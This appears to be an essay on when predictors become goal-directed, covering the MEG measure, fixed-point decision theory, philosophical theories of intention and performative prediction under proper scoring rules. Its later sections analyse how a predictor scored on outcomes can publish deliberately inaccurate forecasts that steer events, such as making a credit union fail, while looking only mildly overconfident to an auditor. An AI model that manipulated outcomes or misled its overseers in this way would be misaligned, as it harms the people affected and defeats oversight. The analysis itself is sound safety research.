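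If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing between two directions gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has the maximum MEG for two options, 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MEG is zero for a system that acts at random and for any goal that the system cannot affect.

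We can apply this to the bank by considering only the choice among the three self-consistent forecasts, so the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10. We assume that half the questions are about failure and half about survival, and that the original and mirrored reactions are equally common in each half. For the nearest-forecast rule, we also assume that the last forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

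None of the four rules then has any goal-directedness towards the bank's survival or its failure, which the measure doesn't distinguish. The best-score rule has the maximum goal-directedness towards the log score, 1.10. The smallest-number rule has 0.15 towards the log score, because it never picks the middle forecast, and that forecast happens to leave the outcome most uncertain.

The smallest-number rule also has maximum goal-directedness towards announcing small numbers. We learn little from this, because any system that doesn't act at random has maximum goal-directedness towards its own outputs, given a flexible enough choice of goals. MacDermott and colleagues similarly say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

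The result for the nearest-forecast rule depends heavily on the sample of cases. If the last forecast had always given a 0.25 chance of failure, the rule's goal-directedness towards survival would be 1.10 instead of zero. The paper acknowledges this weakness, which exists because MEG describes behaviour only in the situations that actually arise. The authors suggest that deliberately changing the system's circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to separate true goals from spurious ones. But they point out that Kenton and colleagues' test can give different results on essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller labels some of its variables as mechanisms.

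More recent work has not settled on a definition. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any system with outputs can be described as goal-directed, even a rock with the "goal" of rolling downhill, and that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines an agent only relative to a stated goal and standard of rationality, and notes that anything with a mechanism would count as an agent if every goal were allowed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as an open problem. The bank example partly avoids this difficulty because we can name the candidate goals in advance and test each one separately.

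### What each rule optimizes

| Rule | Same target whatever the last forecast? | Agent when the model includes the score? | MEG towards the bank's survival | MEG towards the log score | What it optimizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | No | No | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Smallest number | Yes, for a given wording | No | 0 | 0.15 | A property of the forecast |
| Nearest to last forecast | No | No | 0 | Below 0.01 | Nothing beyond staying close to the last forecast |
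| Best expected score | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1.10 | How predictable the world is |

The coin toss and the nearest-forecast rule select a forecast without optimizing the outcome. The smallest-number rule optimizes a property of the forecast, and its effect on the bank depends on how people word the question.

The best-score rule is harder to classify, because a score depends on both the forecast and the event. But all three candidates are accurate once announced, so their expected scores differ only because they make the bank's fate more or less certain. Choosing by score therefore means optimizing a state of the world, namely its predictability. A forecaster who does this is goal-directed in the sense used from here on, meaning that she brings about a kind of outcome by adapting to circumstances and would behave differently if her effects changed.

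The argument's sixth premise, that systematically favouring some kinds of outcome amounts to optimization or having a goal, is therefore too broad. If every customer asks how likely a bank is to fail, the smallest-number rule systematically favours survival. Flint's definition would count this as optimization, and the effect on depositors would be the same as if the predictor had a goal. But nothing in the rule would keep a bank safe if a customer asked how likely it was to survive.

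## Choosing a belief as a way of acting

Suppose the forecaster in the bank example adopts a fifth rule and announces the self-consistent forecast that leads to the result she likes best. If she wants the bank to survive, she announces 0.20 under the original reaction and a 0.05 chance of failure under the mirrored one. Rewording the question or changing her last forecast makes no difference. She clearly has a goal. Some researchers treat every decision as a choice of this kind, in which an agent acts by choosing a self-fulfilling belief about what it will do.

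AlexMennen (2018) set out the idea in *When wishful thinking works* and credited it to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. Demski and others later developed it into fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), in which an agent's own belief influences the world whether or not anyone announces it.

### Two constraints on belief

Decision theory usually starts from an agent that already has a probability for everything. If the world responds to what the agent believes, the agent is stuck with whatever results its starting beliefs bring about. In FixDT, the agent instead starts with a map b, where b(p) is the probability distribution it thinks would be correct if it adopted the distribution p. The map is the agent's model of the reaction function f. If the agent thinks its beliefs have no influence, b(p) is the same for every p, and the map amounts to an ordinary set of starting beliefs.

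The agent then settles on one distribution under two constraints:

1. The epistemic constraint requires b(p) = p. By the agent's own lights, the belief must still be correct once adopted.
2. The instrumental constraint requires the best of the beliefs that pass this test:

p* = argmax E_p[U], over all p with b(p) = p.

Here U gives a value to each way the world could turn out, and E_p is the average of those values under p.

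As with public forecasts, a continuous b guarantees that at least one belief passes. If b is not continuous, there may be none. For example, the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 1/2" is true if the agent gives it less than 1/2 and false otherwise, so no probability is correct. Demski answers that b describes how the agent forms beliefs, and that no agent knows its own probabilities with perfect precision. If b falls steeply from 1 to 0 around 1/2 instead of jumping, it has a fixed point.

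### Deciding by predicting oneself

Suppose an agent acts as it believes it will act. A commuter can take the train, which gets her to work on time with probability 0.9, or the bus, which does so with probability 0.6. Arriving on time is worth 100 to her and arriving late is worth nothing. Let q be the probability she assigns to taking the train, and suppose she then takes it with probability q.

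Every value of q is self-consistent. If she believes there is a 30% chance that she will take the train, there is a 30% chance, and the same holds for any other number. The epistemic constraint therefore tells her nothing about which to choose. Her expected utility is

90q + 60(1 − q) = 60 + 30q,

which is highest at q = 1. She becomes certain that she will take the train, and she takes it. If a strike cuts the train's chance of being on time to 0.3, the formula becomes 60 − 30q, the best belief is q = 0, and she takes the bus.

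The same reasoning works for any number of actions. If action i has expected utility u_i and the agent gives it probability q_i, the agent's overall expected utility is the sum of q_i × u_i. This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest u_i, and it reaches that value when all the probability is on a best action. Choosing the best fixed point therefore gives the ordinary rule of taking the action with the highest expected utility.

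The commuter can choose only what depends on her beliefs. She can't decide that the bus is never late, because it would still be late 40% of the time and b would correct her belief. In this picture, actions are the parts of the world that follow the agent's beliefs, so nothing has to be labelled an "action" in advance. A robot's motor starting counts as an action if an engineer wires the motor to start when the robot assigns a high enough probability to its starting.

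The short post *On decision-prediction fixed points* reaches a similar view from the other direction. It argues that an agent with a good enough model of itself would be making a decision by predicting its own next step, and that its real decision is which of many self-consistent beliefs to adopt. Someone who believes she is competent may work at improving and become so, while someone who believes the opposite may give up. The post concludes that akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, is a failure to predict oneself. A commenter replied that a person is more like two agents sharing a skull, one of which writes blog posts while the other prefers to stay in bed, and that predicting this accurately doesn't stop it. The reply seems right. If believing that I'll get up at six doesn't get me up, the belief isn't a fixed point, and I don't have that option to choose. The equivalence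 needs actions that really do follow beliefs. (Some philosophers have argued that human intentions are beliefs of this kind.)

### A placebo that works if you believe in it

Beliefs can also affect things that nobody would call an action. In AlexMennen's example, a placebo can cure a patient if she believes it will work, even if she knows it is a placebo. Suppose her chance of recovery is 0.10 if she gives recovery a probability of 0.4 or less, rises linearly to 0.80 at a probability of 0.6, and stays at 0.80 above that. Her self-consistent beliefs are then 0.10, 0.52 and 0.80. If recovery is worth 100 and continued illness 0, these beliefs have expected utilities of 10, 52 and 80. She may as well believe 0.80, since that belief will be accurate and she will probably recover.

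AlexMennen gives a reason to consider only self-consistent beliefs, even though a false one might have better effects. Someone who picks a belief for its effects is already acting as if she expects those effects. Take a student who studies harder the less confident she is, so that her chance of passing an exam is 0.9 − 0.4p when she believes it is p. Her only self-consistent belief is about 0.64. She might try to believe she will certainly fail, because her chance would then be 0.9. But if she picks that belief for this reason, she really expects to pass with probability 0.9, and her chance is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54.

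This protects a believer from her own wishful thinking, but a forecaster can still publish a number she doesn't believe. An adviser could tell the student that she is certain to fail while correctly expecting her to pass. A public forecaster stays at the fixed points only if something makes her publish what she believes.

### What accuracy leaves open

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case that has no instrumental constraint. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, about to try to leap across, and confidence helps him. If he believes to degree x that he will succeed, his chance of success is exactly x:

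f(x) = x, for every x from 0 to 1.

Greaves asks what it is epistemically rational for Bob to believe, leaving aside his wish to survive. Every answer is correct once he believes it, as with the commuter's prediction about the train. Under FixDT, he should believe x = 1 because he wants to get across, but evidence and accuracy alone don't single out that belief.

If Bob chose his belief only for its accuracy, as measured by squared error, he would be indifferent between certain success and certain death. The squared-error penalty is the square of the gap between his belief and what happens (counted as 1 or 0). For a belief x, his expected penalty is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 if he believes 0.5 and zero if he believes either 0 or 1.

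Another of Greaves's cases shows that rewarding accuracy differs from imposing the epistemic constraint. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, x is 1, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out, and her total expected penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she persuades herself that the first child is not there, x is 0 and all ten come out. She can predict this with certainty, so her only penalty is 1, for her false belief about the first child. The false belief has the lower total penalty, but FixDT rules it out because Emily's map b puts the probability that the first child is there at 1 whatever she believes.

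### Learning what one controls

So far the agents have known how the world would respond to them. A real agent would have to learn this, and Demski is pessimistic about his own theory on this point. The agent sees only what happens, not how probable it was, and only under the beliefs it adopts. If it could try each belief and observe the resulting probability, the task would be simple curve-fitting.

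Suppose the agent's map is a weighted average of several hypotheses, each of which pulls the agent's probabilities in some direction. After each outcome, the agent gives more weight to the hypotheses that pulled towards it. The placebo patient gives half her weight to the true reaction function and half to a gloomy hypothesis, under which the correct probability is always halfway between whatever she believes and 0.10. If she considers believing 0.80, the true hypothesis returns 0.80 and the gloomy one returns 0.45. The average is 0.625, so the belief fails the epistemic constraint. Only a belief of 0.10 passes. She adopts it and recovers one time in ten, as both hypotheses predicted, so she can never learn from what she observes which hypothesis is true.

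Stability helps if she somehow gets close to the better belief. If she believes 0.75, her chance of recovery is 0.80, so as she learns from experience, hypotheses that move her belief towards 0.80 gain weight. Near the unstable point at 0.52, learning moves her away from it. If she believes 0.50, her chance is 0.45, so hypotheses that lower her belief gain weight. Demski concludes that an agent can perhaps learn the stable fixed points but not the unstable ones. This may be a serious loss, because the stable ones could be terrible even if an unstable one is wonderful.

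His illustration is a news network that reports how many bank runs to expect. The network insists on accuracy and, when several forecasts would be accurate, picks the one with the fewest runs. About 5% more runs happen than it forecasts. A forecast of zero would come true, but from any other starting point honest revision raises the forecast, for example from 100 to 105 to about 110. The executives therefore order reporters to cut every honest forecast by 10%. If the honest forecast is simply the last observed number, each published figure is then 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the one before, and the runs dwindle. But the published numbers are no longer honest forecasts, and viewers who notice the cut can correct for it.

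Some of Demski's readers thought he was too pessimistic. One argued that any agent may miss a good option that it never tries. For example, if doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes created utopia, nobody would find out. The same reader suggested using nearby beliefs to locate unstable points. A patient who learned that believing 0.45 pushes her down and believing 0.60 pushes her up could infer a fixed point in between. Demski accepted the handstand comparison but replied that an agent that adopts only beliefs it considers self-consistent can't confirm a fixed point that it doesn't already believe in. He also thought that any hypothesis that kept a belief at an unstable point would lose influence, because it would get no reliable reward for doing so. The two didn't settle the last point.

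A reviewer of the theory saw little wrong with being limited to stable fixed points, and sketched how an agent with that limit could learn which part of the world it controls. For example, an agent might face two lamps, one that lights if the agent is confident that it will and one that follows a fair coin, without knowing which is which. If it gives each lamp a one-half chance of being the one it controls, it can consistently believe that each has a 0.75 chance of lighting, the average of 1 (if it controls the lamp) and 0.5 (if it doesn't). The lamp it controls then lights every time. The other has about a 97% chance of failing to light at least once within five rounds, and when that happens, the agent learns that this lamp follows the coin. From then on, the agent can make the lamp it controls light or stay dark by believing that it will, and it gives the other a 0.5 chance of lighting.

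The sketch works if the controllable lamp exaggerates the agent's confidence, which makes "on" and "off" stable. If the lamp did the opposite of what the agent expected, there would be only one fixed point and nothing to choose. The commuter falls between these cases. Her actions copy her beliefs exactly, so her reaction function has a slope of 1 everywhere, and experience moves her beliefs neither towards a fixed point nor away from it. Control is therefore hard to learn in the simplest version of the equivalence. An engineer could bias the robot's motors towards good results so that only the best actions were fixed points, but then part of the selection would happen in the motors.

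### Which predictors this makes into agents

The equivalence shows that predicting and acting can be a single process. A predictor that ranks its self-consistent forecasts by the value of their outcomes is an agent in the ordinary sense, even if it outputs only accurate probabilities. How much it can achieve depends on which fixed points are available. The commuter can bring about either of her options, while the bank's forecaster has only three results to choose from. The presence of other people need not weaken the chooser. AlexMennen considers a game in which one player picks the best fixed point and the other responds as well as possible. The result is the Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing alone) that is best for the player who picks.

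All of this comes from the instrumental constraint. The equivalence doesn't apply to a predictor that satisfies only the epistemic constraint, because that predictor doesn't use U. Any single choice can be described as maximizing some utility function. For example, a forecaster who announces 0.20 once can be described as wanting the bank to survive. But no fixed preference about the bank's fate fits the smallest-number rule, because the rule's result reverses when a customer rewords the question.

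One commenter proposed defining utility by an agent's tendency to move from one fixed point to another. By that standard, a predictor that keeps revising its forecast would count as preferring the bank's failure if it started at 0.50 and the bank's survival if it started at 0.40, but this only restates which fixed point each starting forecast leads to.

The best-score rule fits the equivalence only if U measures the predictor's score rather than what happens to the bank. A predictor that breaks ties this way would choose its beliefs as a way of acting.

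## Intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs

Some philosophers think that when people decide what to do, they choose what to believe about their own future actions. On this view, a woman who decides to have soup for lunch has formed the belief that she will eat soup, and she makes it true by eating soup. The debate goes back to a book by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

### The shopper and the detective

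Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists match. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he should correct it.

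Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains. When a belief or a record doesn't match the world, it ought to change, but when an intention or an order doesn't match, the world ought to change instead. In Kissine's (2007) summary, John Searle put the point in terms of responsibility, with the believer at fault for a belief that doesn't match the world and the world at fault for an intention that goes unfulfilled.

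The same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting failure because she has done too little work, or she may have decided to fail to impress someone. Anscombe distinguished the two by how the speaker would answer the question "Why?", because she did not think an intuitive sense of the difference was a good enough foundation for a theory. A student making a prediction would give evidence that she will fail, while one who intends to fail would explain what is good about failing.

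A public forecast is harder to classify. Suppose the shopper reads the detective's notebook and buys whatever is written there. The detective still wants an accurate record and would correct any error. But any list he writes will be accurate, so wanting accuracy doesn't help him choose what to write.

### Velleman's theory

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), the American philosopher J. David Velleman argues that people are in this position with respect to themselves. They have a standing desire to know what they are doing. They could satisfy it by watching themselves and updating their beliefs, but it is easier to do what they already expect to do. The desire therefore disposes them to "undertake only those actions which you're aware of expecting yourself to perform" (quoted in a 1992 review of the book).

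For Velleman, an intention is an expectation that makes itself true, that a person forms because he wants it to come true, and that represents itself as working in this way. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, shows why the desire matters. An insomniac believes he won't fall asleep, the belief keeps him awake, and he knows it does. Nobody would say he intends to stay awake. If he held the belief because he wanted to stay awake, it would look much more like an intention.

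Some invented numbers show how an expectation could have this effect. Suppose a diner's appetite for soup has strength 4, her appetite for salad has strength 3, and her desire to know what she is doing adds 2 to whichever she expects to order. She will order soup if she expects soup (6 to 3) and salad if she expects salad (5 to 4), so either expectation would come true. But if her appetite for soup were 6, she would order soup even when she expected salad, and only one expectation would be correct. She can therefore choose what to believe only when her other motives are fairly evenly balanced.

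In "Epistemic Freedom", a paper from the same year, Velleman used this to explain why the future seems open to people who are deciding. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes his distinction between two kinds of openness. The future is metaphysically open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't fix what will happen, and epistemically open if they don't fix what one must say to describe it correctly. An observer who knew everything about the diner might deduce that she will have soup. The diner could still say "salad" without error, because if she said it, she would have salad.

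*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* favours a simpler explanation, in which people seem free partly because their evidence doesn't settle how they will decide. That uncertainty can be missing even when more than one forecast would come true if made. A diner who has ordered soup every day for ten years has excellent evidence about what she will say, even if "salad" would also come true once she said it.

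Since both expectations would be correct, something else has to settle which one she forms. Velleman answers that people also want their conduct to make sense to them. The diner will tend to expect the lunch she can best explain, given what she knows about her tastes, habits and plans. If she has a cold and always eats soup when she is ill, she will expect soup. In a later book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *How We Get Along*, Velleman adds that people can make sense of themselves more easily if others can understand them too, so they have reason to take part in familiar social routines.

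This closely resembles a predictor that acts by forecasting. The diner's beliefs about lunch have more than one fixed point, and she chooses among them by intelligibility. In FixDT, the agent picks the self-consistent belief with the best outcome, while Velleman's agent picks the one that makes her easiest to understand. Her desires matter because they help explain what she does. Her rule is therefore closer to a preference for predictable worlds, though it covers only her own behaviour.

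### Wishful thinking and leaps of faith

If deciding means believing, then people form beliefs about the future without first having enough evidence for them. In 1971 Paul Grice objected that this would make every decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) recounts. He thought that the decision itself contains no belief. On his account, people know what they are going to do because they notice what they have decided, consider what they know about their own abilities, and infer that they will probably do it.

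Velleman and Gilbert Harman reply that a belief doesn't need evidence in advance if there will be enough evidence once someone holds it. The diner has no grounds for expecting salad until she expects it. Once she does, her expectation is good evidence, because she knows she tends to do what she expects.

The 1992 reviewer rejects this reply, arguing that even if the belief and its justification arrive at the same instant, the belief comes first logically, so the diner forms it without justification. When she tells a waiter "I'll have the salad", she is giving an instruction and making a prediction that presupposes it. The reviewer also denies that self-fulfilling expectations are true, because a true belief has to conform to a reality that doesn't depend on it. This seems too strong. By that standard, the 0.95 forecast for the bank would not be correct, because it causes the run that makes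 it accurate. The point about justification is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how a forecaster arrives at her forecast, not whether the forecast is accurate.

Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, supports the worry with a case from William James that resembles Greaves's case of Bob at the chasm. A climber in the Alps has no evidence that he can make a terrible leap, and he will succeed only if he is confident. Langton asks whether anyone could form a belief in this way, and whether doing so would be rational.

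Holton gives a case that best illustrates her doubt about whether it is possible. A box contains a square of card that has whatever colour you believe it to have. You would be correct to believe it is red, or that it is blue, but most people will find that they can't believe either. Knowing that a belief would be true if one held it doesn't seem to be enough to produce it. The diner, unlike the person with the box, has appetites, habits and a wish to make sense of herself, which favour one answer. If the comparison is fair, even a very good reasoner who aims only at accuracy won't form a belief in such cases, and needs something else to settle on one.

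Langton also argues that Velleman's theory makes people badly wrong about themselves every time they intend something. If someone asks a shopper whether she put butter in her basket in order to know what she was doing, she will say no. Velleman compares the desire for self-knowledge to the aim of avoiding pain while moving about, which guides people without their thinking of it. But someone who learned that she had been avoiding pain might answer, "Perhaps so, I hadn't realized," whereas the shopper would flatly deny the motive that Velleman gives her.

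### Doubtful intentions and unwanted beliefs

Donald Davidson objected that people can intend things they don't expect to achieve. His example was a man who presses hard while writing to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally, yet know only that he is trying to.

One reply is that the man intends only to try. This sounds wrong if he tries and fails, because he then hasn't done everything he intended. The reply also has trouble with forgetful people, who may doubt that they will even try. John Brunero has argued that it stops the belief theory from explaining what its defenders wanted it to explain. In *Trying Cognitivism*, Archer answers him with a fuller account of trying and intending to try.

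Another reply allows beliefs to come in degrees. If the man produces ten legible copies 40% of the time when he sets out to and never otherwise, then forming the intention raises the probability from 0 to 0.40, and 0.40 is a self-consistent belief. Davidson's case therefore poses little difficulty for a theory about forecasts, which are already probabilities. But a belief of 0.40 doesn't show whether the man intends to make ten copies or merely thinks he might. To tell the two apart, one also has to know what he wants.

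Michael Bratman attacked a different part of Velleman's theory, the claim that reasoning about what to do is a kind of reasoning about what is true. Davidson had already called the difference between reasons for acting and reasons for believing the strongest argument against treating intentions as beliefs. Bratman's challenge concerns means and ends. Suppose a woman intends to fly to Paris and believes that she must buy a ticket to get there, but has no intention of buying one. Velleman can say that she has failed to draw a conclusion from her own beliefs, but she could repair that failure by predicting that she will somehow end up with a ticket. She ought to decide to buy one, and it isn't clear how a rule about consistent belief could require this.

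Bratman also raised what he called the problem of promiscuity. If people want to do whatever they expect to do, then someone who expects to trip over a step should feel some pull towards tripping. Her wish to stay upright is presumably much stronger and would outweigh it. But if she expects to mispronounce a foreign word and doesn't much care either way, the desire for self-knowledge should lead her to mispronounce it on purpose, which is hard to believe. The objection would apply equally to a predictor with only a drive to be right. Such a predictor would be as motivated to bring about a bank's failure as its survival, depending on which it had forecast.

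Bratman thinks intentions are plans. A person with an intention tends to stick to it without reconsidering, and works out further steps from it. *Two teleological creation myths* reports Velleman's doubts about this account. The first is about what role it leaves for intentions to act now. Plans are clearly useful for next week, but it is less obvious why someone who is already acting should need one.

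### Believing because something is worth doing

In *Intending is Believing* (2018), Marušić and Schwenkler keep the claim that intentions are beliefs but give up Velleman's account of what produces them. They think an intention is a belief that one will do something, based on reasons for doing it. The student who decides to fail and the student who expects to fail both believe they will fail, but only the first bases that belief on reasons for failing.

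The paper gives three arguments for this. First, when a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, he works out the answer by considering the cost, the company and his obligations, instead of looking for evidence about his own behaviour. Second, he expresses his decision as a plain statement of fact, "I'll be there." Third, people plan around their intentions as they plan around their beliefs. For example, a woman who intends to be in Paris in February arranges to meet friends there and not in New York. Marušić and Schwenkler admit that other theories can account for all of this, but think theirs does so most simply.

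They deal with doubt by distinguishing two ways an intention can be partial. Someone may not have fully made up her mind, or she may have decided on something conditionally, such as flying to Paris unless the airline is on strike. A basketball player who might miss a free throw intends to score on condition he doesn't shoot it wrongly. This case is less convincing, because the condition comes close to meaning he will score unless he misses.

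They say that their theory does not cover beliefs that come true merely because someone holds them, and they deny that the benefits of holding a belief are a good reason to hold it. The climber's faith and the placebo patient's confidence are therefore not intentions, although FixDT treats them in the same way as the commuter's decision to take the train. The same distinction applies to a forecaster who wants the bank to survive. She intends to publish 0.20 because she thinks it worthwhile, but her belief that the bank has a 0.20 chance of failing once she has published is an ordinary prediction based on evidence about depositors.

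Hauthaler (2023), in *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, argues that their defence fails, partly because it can't account for some of the ways people express intentions. *Intention as Belief* (2021) proposes that intending to do something, believing that one will, and its being true that one will are fundamentally the same thing. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, holds that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, but that the belief is not part of the intention. Because philosophers still disagree about whether even human decisions are self-fulfilling beliefs, an argument about predictors can't assume that they are.

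### Moving by predicting

Active inference, a neuroscience theory developed by Karl Friston and his colleagues, applies a similar idea to bodily movement. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction or by moving the body so that the input changes. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations from muscles and joints that a raised arm would produce. Because the arm is still down, the actual signals differ from the prediction, and reflexes contract the muscles until the two match. Meanwhile, the brain has to give little weight to the evidence that the arm is down, or it would correct the prediction and the arm would stay down.

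Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing would surprise them. Friston and others reply that surprise depends on what the animal's model leads it to expect. The surprise of a sensation s under a model m is −ln P(s | m). If an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.6 to eating in daylight and 0.001 to starving in the dark, the surprises are about 0.5 and 6.9. This animal would therefore find being in the dark room very surprising, even though what happens there is easy to predict.

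The reply works only if some expectations don't change with experience. An animal that learned everything from its senses would get used to the room, and the probability would rise from 0.001 towards 1. Defenders of the theory say that evolution has built in certain expectations, such as that the body will stay warm and fed. Critics answer that an expectation which no evidence can change, and which drives behaviour until it comes true, is a desire. They seem to have a point, at least about artificial predictors. A predictor that learned all its expectations from data would have no standing goal and nothing to keep it out of the dark room.

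### What a bare predictor may lack

Velleman's diner has a model of herself in which her expectations help cause what she does. A bare predictor may have no such self-model. It could forecast bank failures from past withdrawals without representing its own announcements, much as John_Maxwell expects of ordinary learning systems.

Even a predictor with a self-model might have no standing motive. The insomniac knows that his belief keeps him awake, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. A predictor could likewise know how depositors will respond to each number without wanting any particular response. A desire to be right would not supply that motive, since it would only lead the predictor to one of the fixed points. The diner also wants to make sense of herself, and she brings that desire to every decision.

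She can also act on her forecast without anyone else's help. She always knows what it is and usually goes along with it. If she expects to have soup and the waiter ignores her, she can call him back, or go home and make some. A forecast of 0.20 can help the bank only if depositors read and believe it. If they stop listening, a predictor that can only publish numbers has no other way to keep the bank open.

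## Predictors scored on what happens

The best-score rule chose among the bank's three self-consistent forecasts, so a forecaster who followed it was always accurate. A predictor that only maximizes its expected score can announce any number, accurate or not. Outcome scoring compares each forecast with what happens after it is announced, so the forecast's own influence counts towards its score. We can work out what such a predictor would do without knowing whether training would produce one.

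The classical theory of scoring rules mostly leaves out forecasts that influence the event they predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point to a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy explicitly assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event.

### Why near-certain outcomes score well

Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecast p when the event's actual probability is q. For the log score,

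S(p, q) = q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

At a fixed point q equals p, so the expected score is

S(p, p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is minus the entropy of the forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero if the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and for a yes-or-no question it is highest at p = 0.5, where it is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the bank example, the expected scores are about −0.50 at 0.20, −0.68 at 0.414 and −0.20 at 0.95, so the predictor announces 0.95 and the bank almost certainly fails. No inaccurate forecast does better, because the bank's chance of failure always lies between 0.20 and 0.95, and −0.20 is the best possible expected score in that range.

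Other strictly proper rules have a similar effect. If a forecaster always announces 0.30, her expected score is a weighted average of her scores if the event happens and if it doesn't, so it follows a straight line as the true probability q changes. Every other announcement has its own line. A strictly proper rule gives the highest expected score for announcing q itself, so a forecaster who always does this is on the highest line at each q. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning that it sags in the middle, so the expected score of a true forecast is a convex function of that forecast.

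No strictly proper rule makes 0.414 the best of the bank's fixed points, because a convex curve can't be highest at the middle of three points. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022) proves that for any fixed point, either all the higher ones or all the lower ones score better. If the forecast covers more than two outcomes, the best fixed point is never a weighted average of the others. Treutlein, Hudson and others wrote this post, which grew into the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues.

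Which fixed point scores best depends on the scoring rule. Symmetric rules, such as the log and squared-error scores, treat an event and its opposite alike, so they favour the fixed point closest to certainty. If we add one point to the squared-error score whenever the bank survives, the rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster with no influence can't affect the bonus. But a forecaster who can influence the outcome can earn the bonus by making a forecast that keeps the bank open.

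| Self-consistent forecast of failure | Log score | Squared error | Squared error, plus 1 if the bank survives | Squared error, plus 1 if the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.414 | −0.68 | −0.24 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

With the bonus for survival, the predictor announces 0.20. The post uses these two lopsided rules to prove that, for either outcome, some strictly proper rule rewards making that outcome more likely. Strict properness therefore doesn't determine which outcome an influential forecaster would favour.

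### When the only accurate forecast loses

Boeken and colleagues split the expected score into two parts, one for the forecaster's error and one for the difficulty of the question. For squared error, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A forecaster with no influence can reduce only the error, (p − q)². Under outcome scoring, q is f(p), so changing the forecast also changes the difficulty, q(1 − q). A predictor may then score best with a somewhat inaccurate forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict.

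Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast "performatively optimal" if it maximizes S(p, f(p)), the expected score with the forecast's influence included. They prove that such a forecast need not be a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed point exists. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is p* but under which some other forecast scores better.

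The proof starts with an audience that makes every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p. Because the score is convex, some forecast p′ then has a better expected score than p*. Next, we pull the reaction slightly towards p*:

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*.

For any α above zero, p* is the only fixed point, because every other forecast misses by α times its distance from p*. But the expected score of p′ changes smoothly as α grows, so p′ still outscores p* in expectation if α is small enough.

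If a credit union's members follow the forecast closely, with p* = 0.60 and α = 0.1, its chance of failure is f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.60, which has an expected log score of −0.67. A predictor that maximizes the log score instead announces about 0.99, so the credit union fails with a probability of about 0.95 and the expected score rises to −0.24. Compared with announcing 0.60, the predictor gains 0.48 because the outcome is less uncertain and loses 0.04 because its forecast is wrong.

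Only one forecast is accurate and this predictor announces a different one, so it is doing more than breaking ties. The argument's second premise, that a capable predictor seeking accuracy announces a fixed point, doesn't apply to this predictor. It also doesn't need several fixed points to steer, so giving a predictor a question with a single safe answer is not enough to make it safe.

An auditor might see only mild overconfidence if the predictor announces 0.99 for each of a thousand such credit unions and about 951 of them fail. Had it announced 0.60, about 600 would have failed. The supplement to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows that the only accurate forecast can be near one end of the scale while the best-scoring forecast is near the other and still almost correct.

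The 2022 post explains the incentive by comparing the predictor to a trader. Suppose a trader thinks the credit union has a 60% chance of failing, and she buys claims that each pay $1 if it fails, at every price up to $0.60. She now profits if it fails. If buying one more claim at $0.61 makes failure slightly more likely, she may accept a small expected loss on that claim because it makes all her other claims more valuable. The post notes that maximizing a proper score is equivalent to trading in such a market.

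### How large the errors are

For the log score, setting the derivative of S(p, f(p)) to zero gives a condition that any performatively optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has to meet:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × p(1 − p) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

The left side is how much the forecast overstates the event's probability, and f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The right side is zero only if the slope is zero or p is 0.5. The predictor's forecast for the original bank was exactly accurate because f is flat around 0.95. If the slope there were 0.1, the predictor would announce about 0.963 when the true chance was 0.951.

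Exact accuracy therefore depends on a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a reaction function drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, a fixed point strictly inside the range has zero probability of also being performatively optimal.

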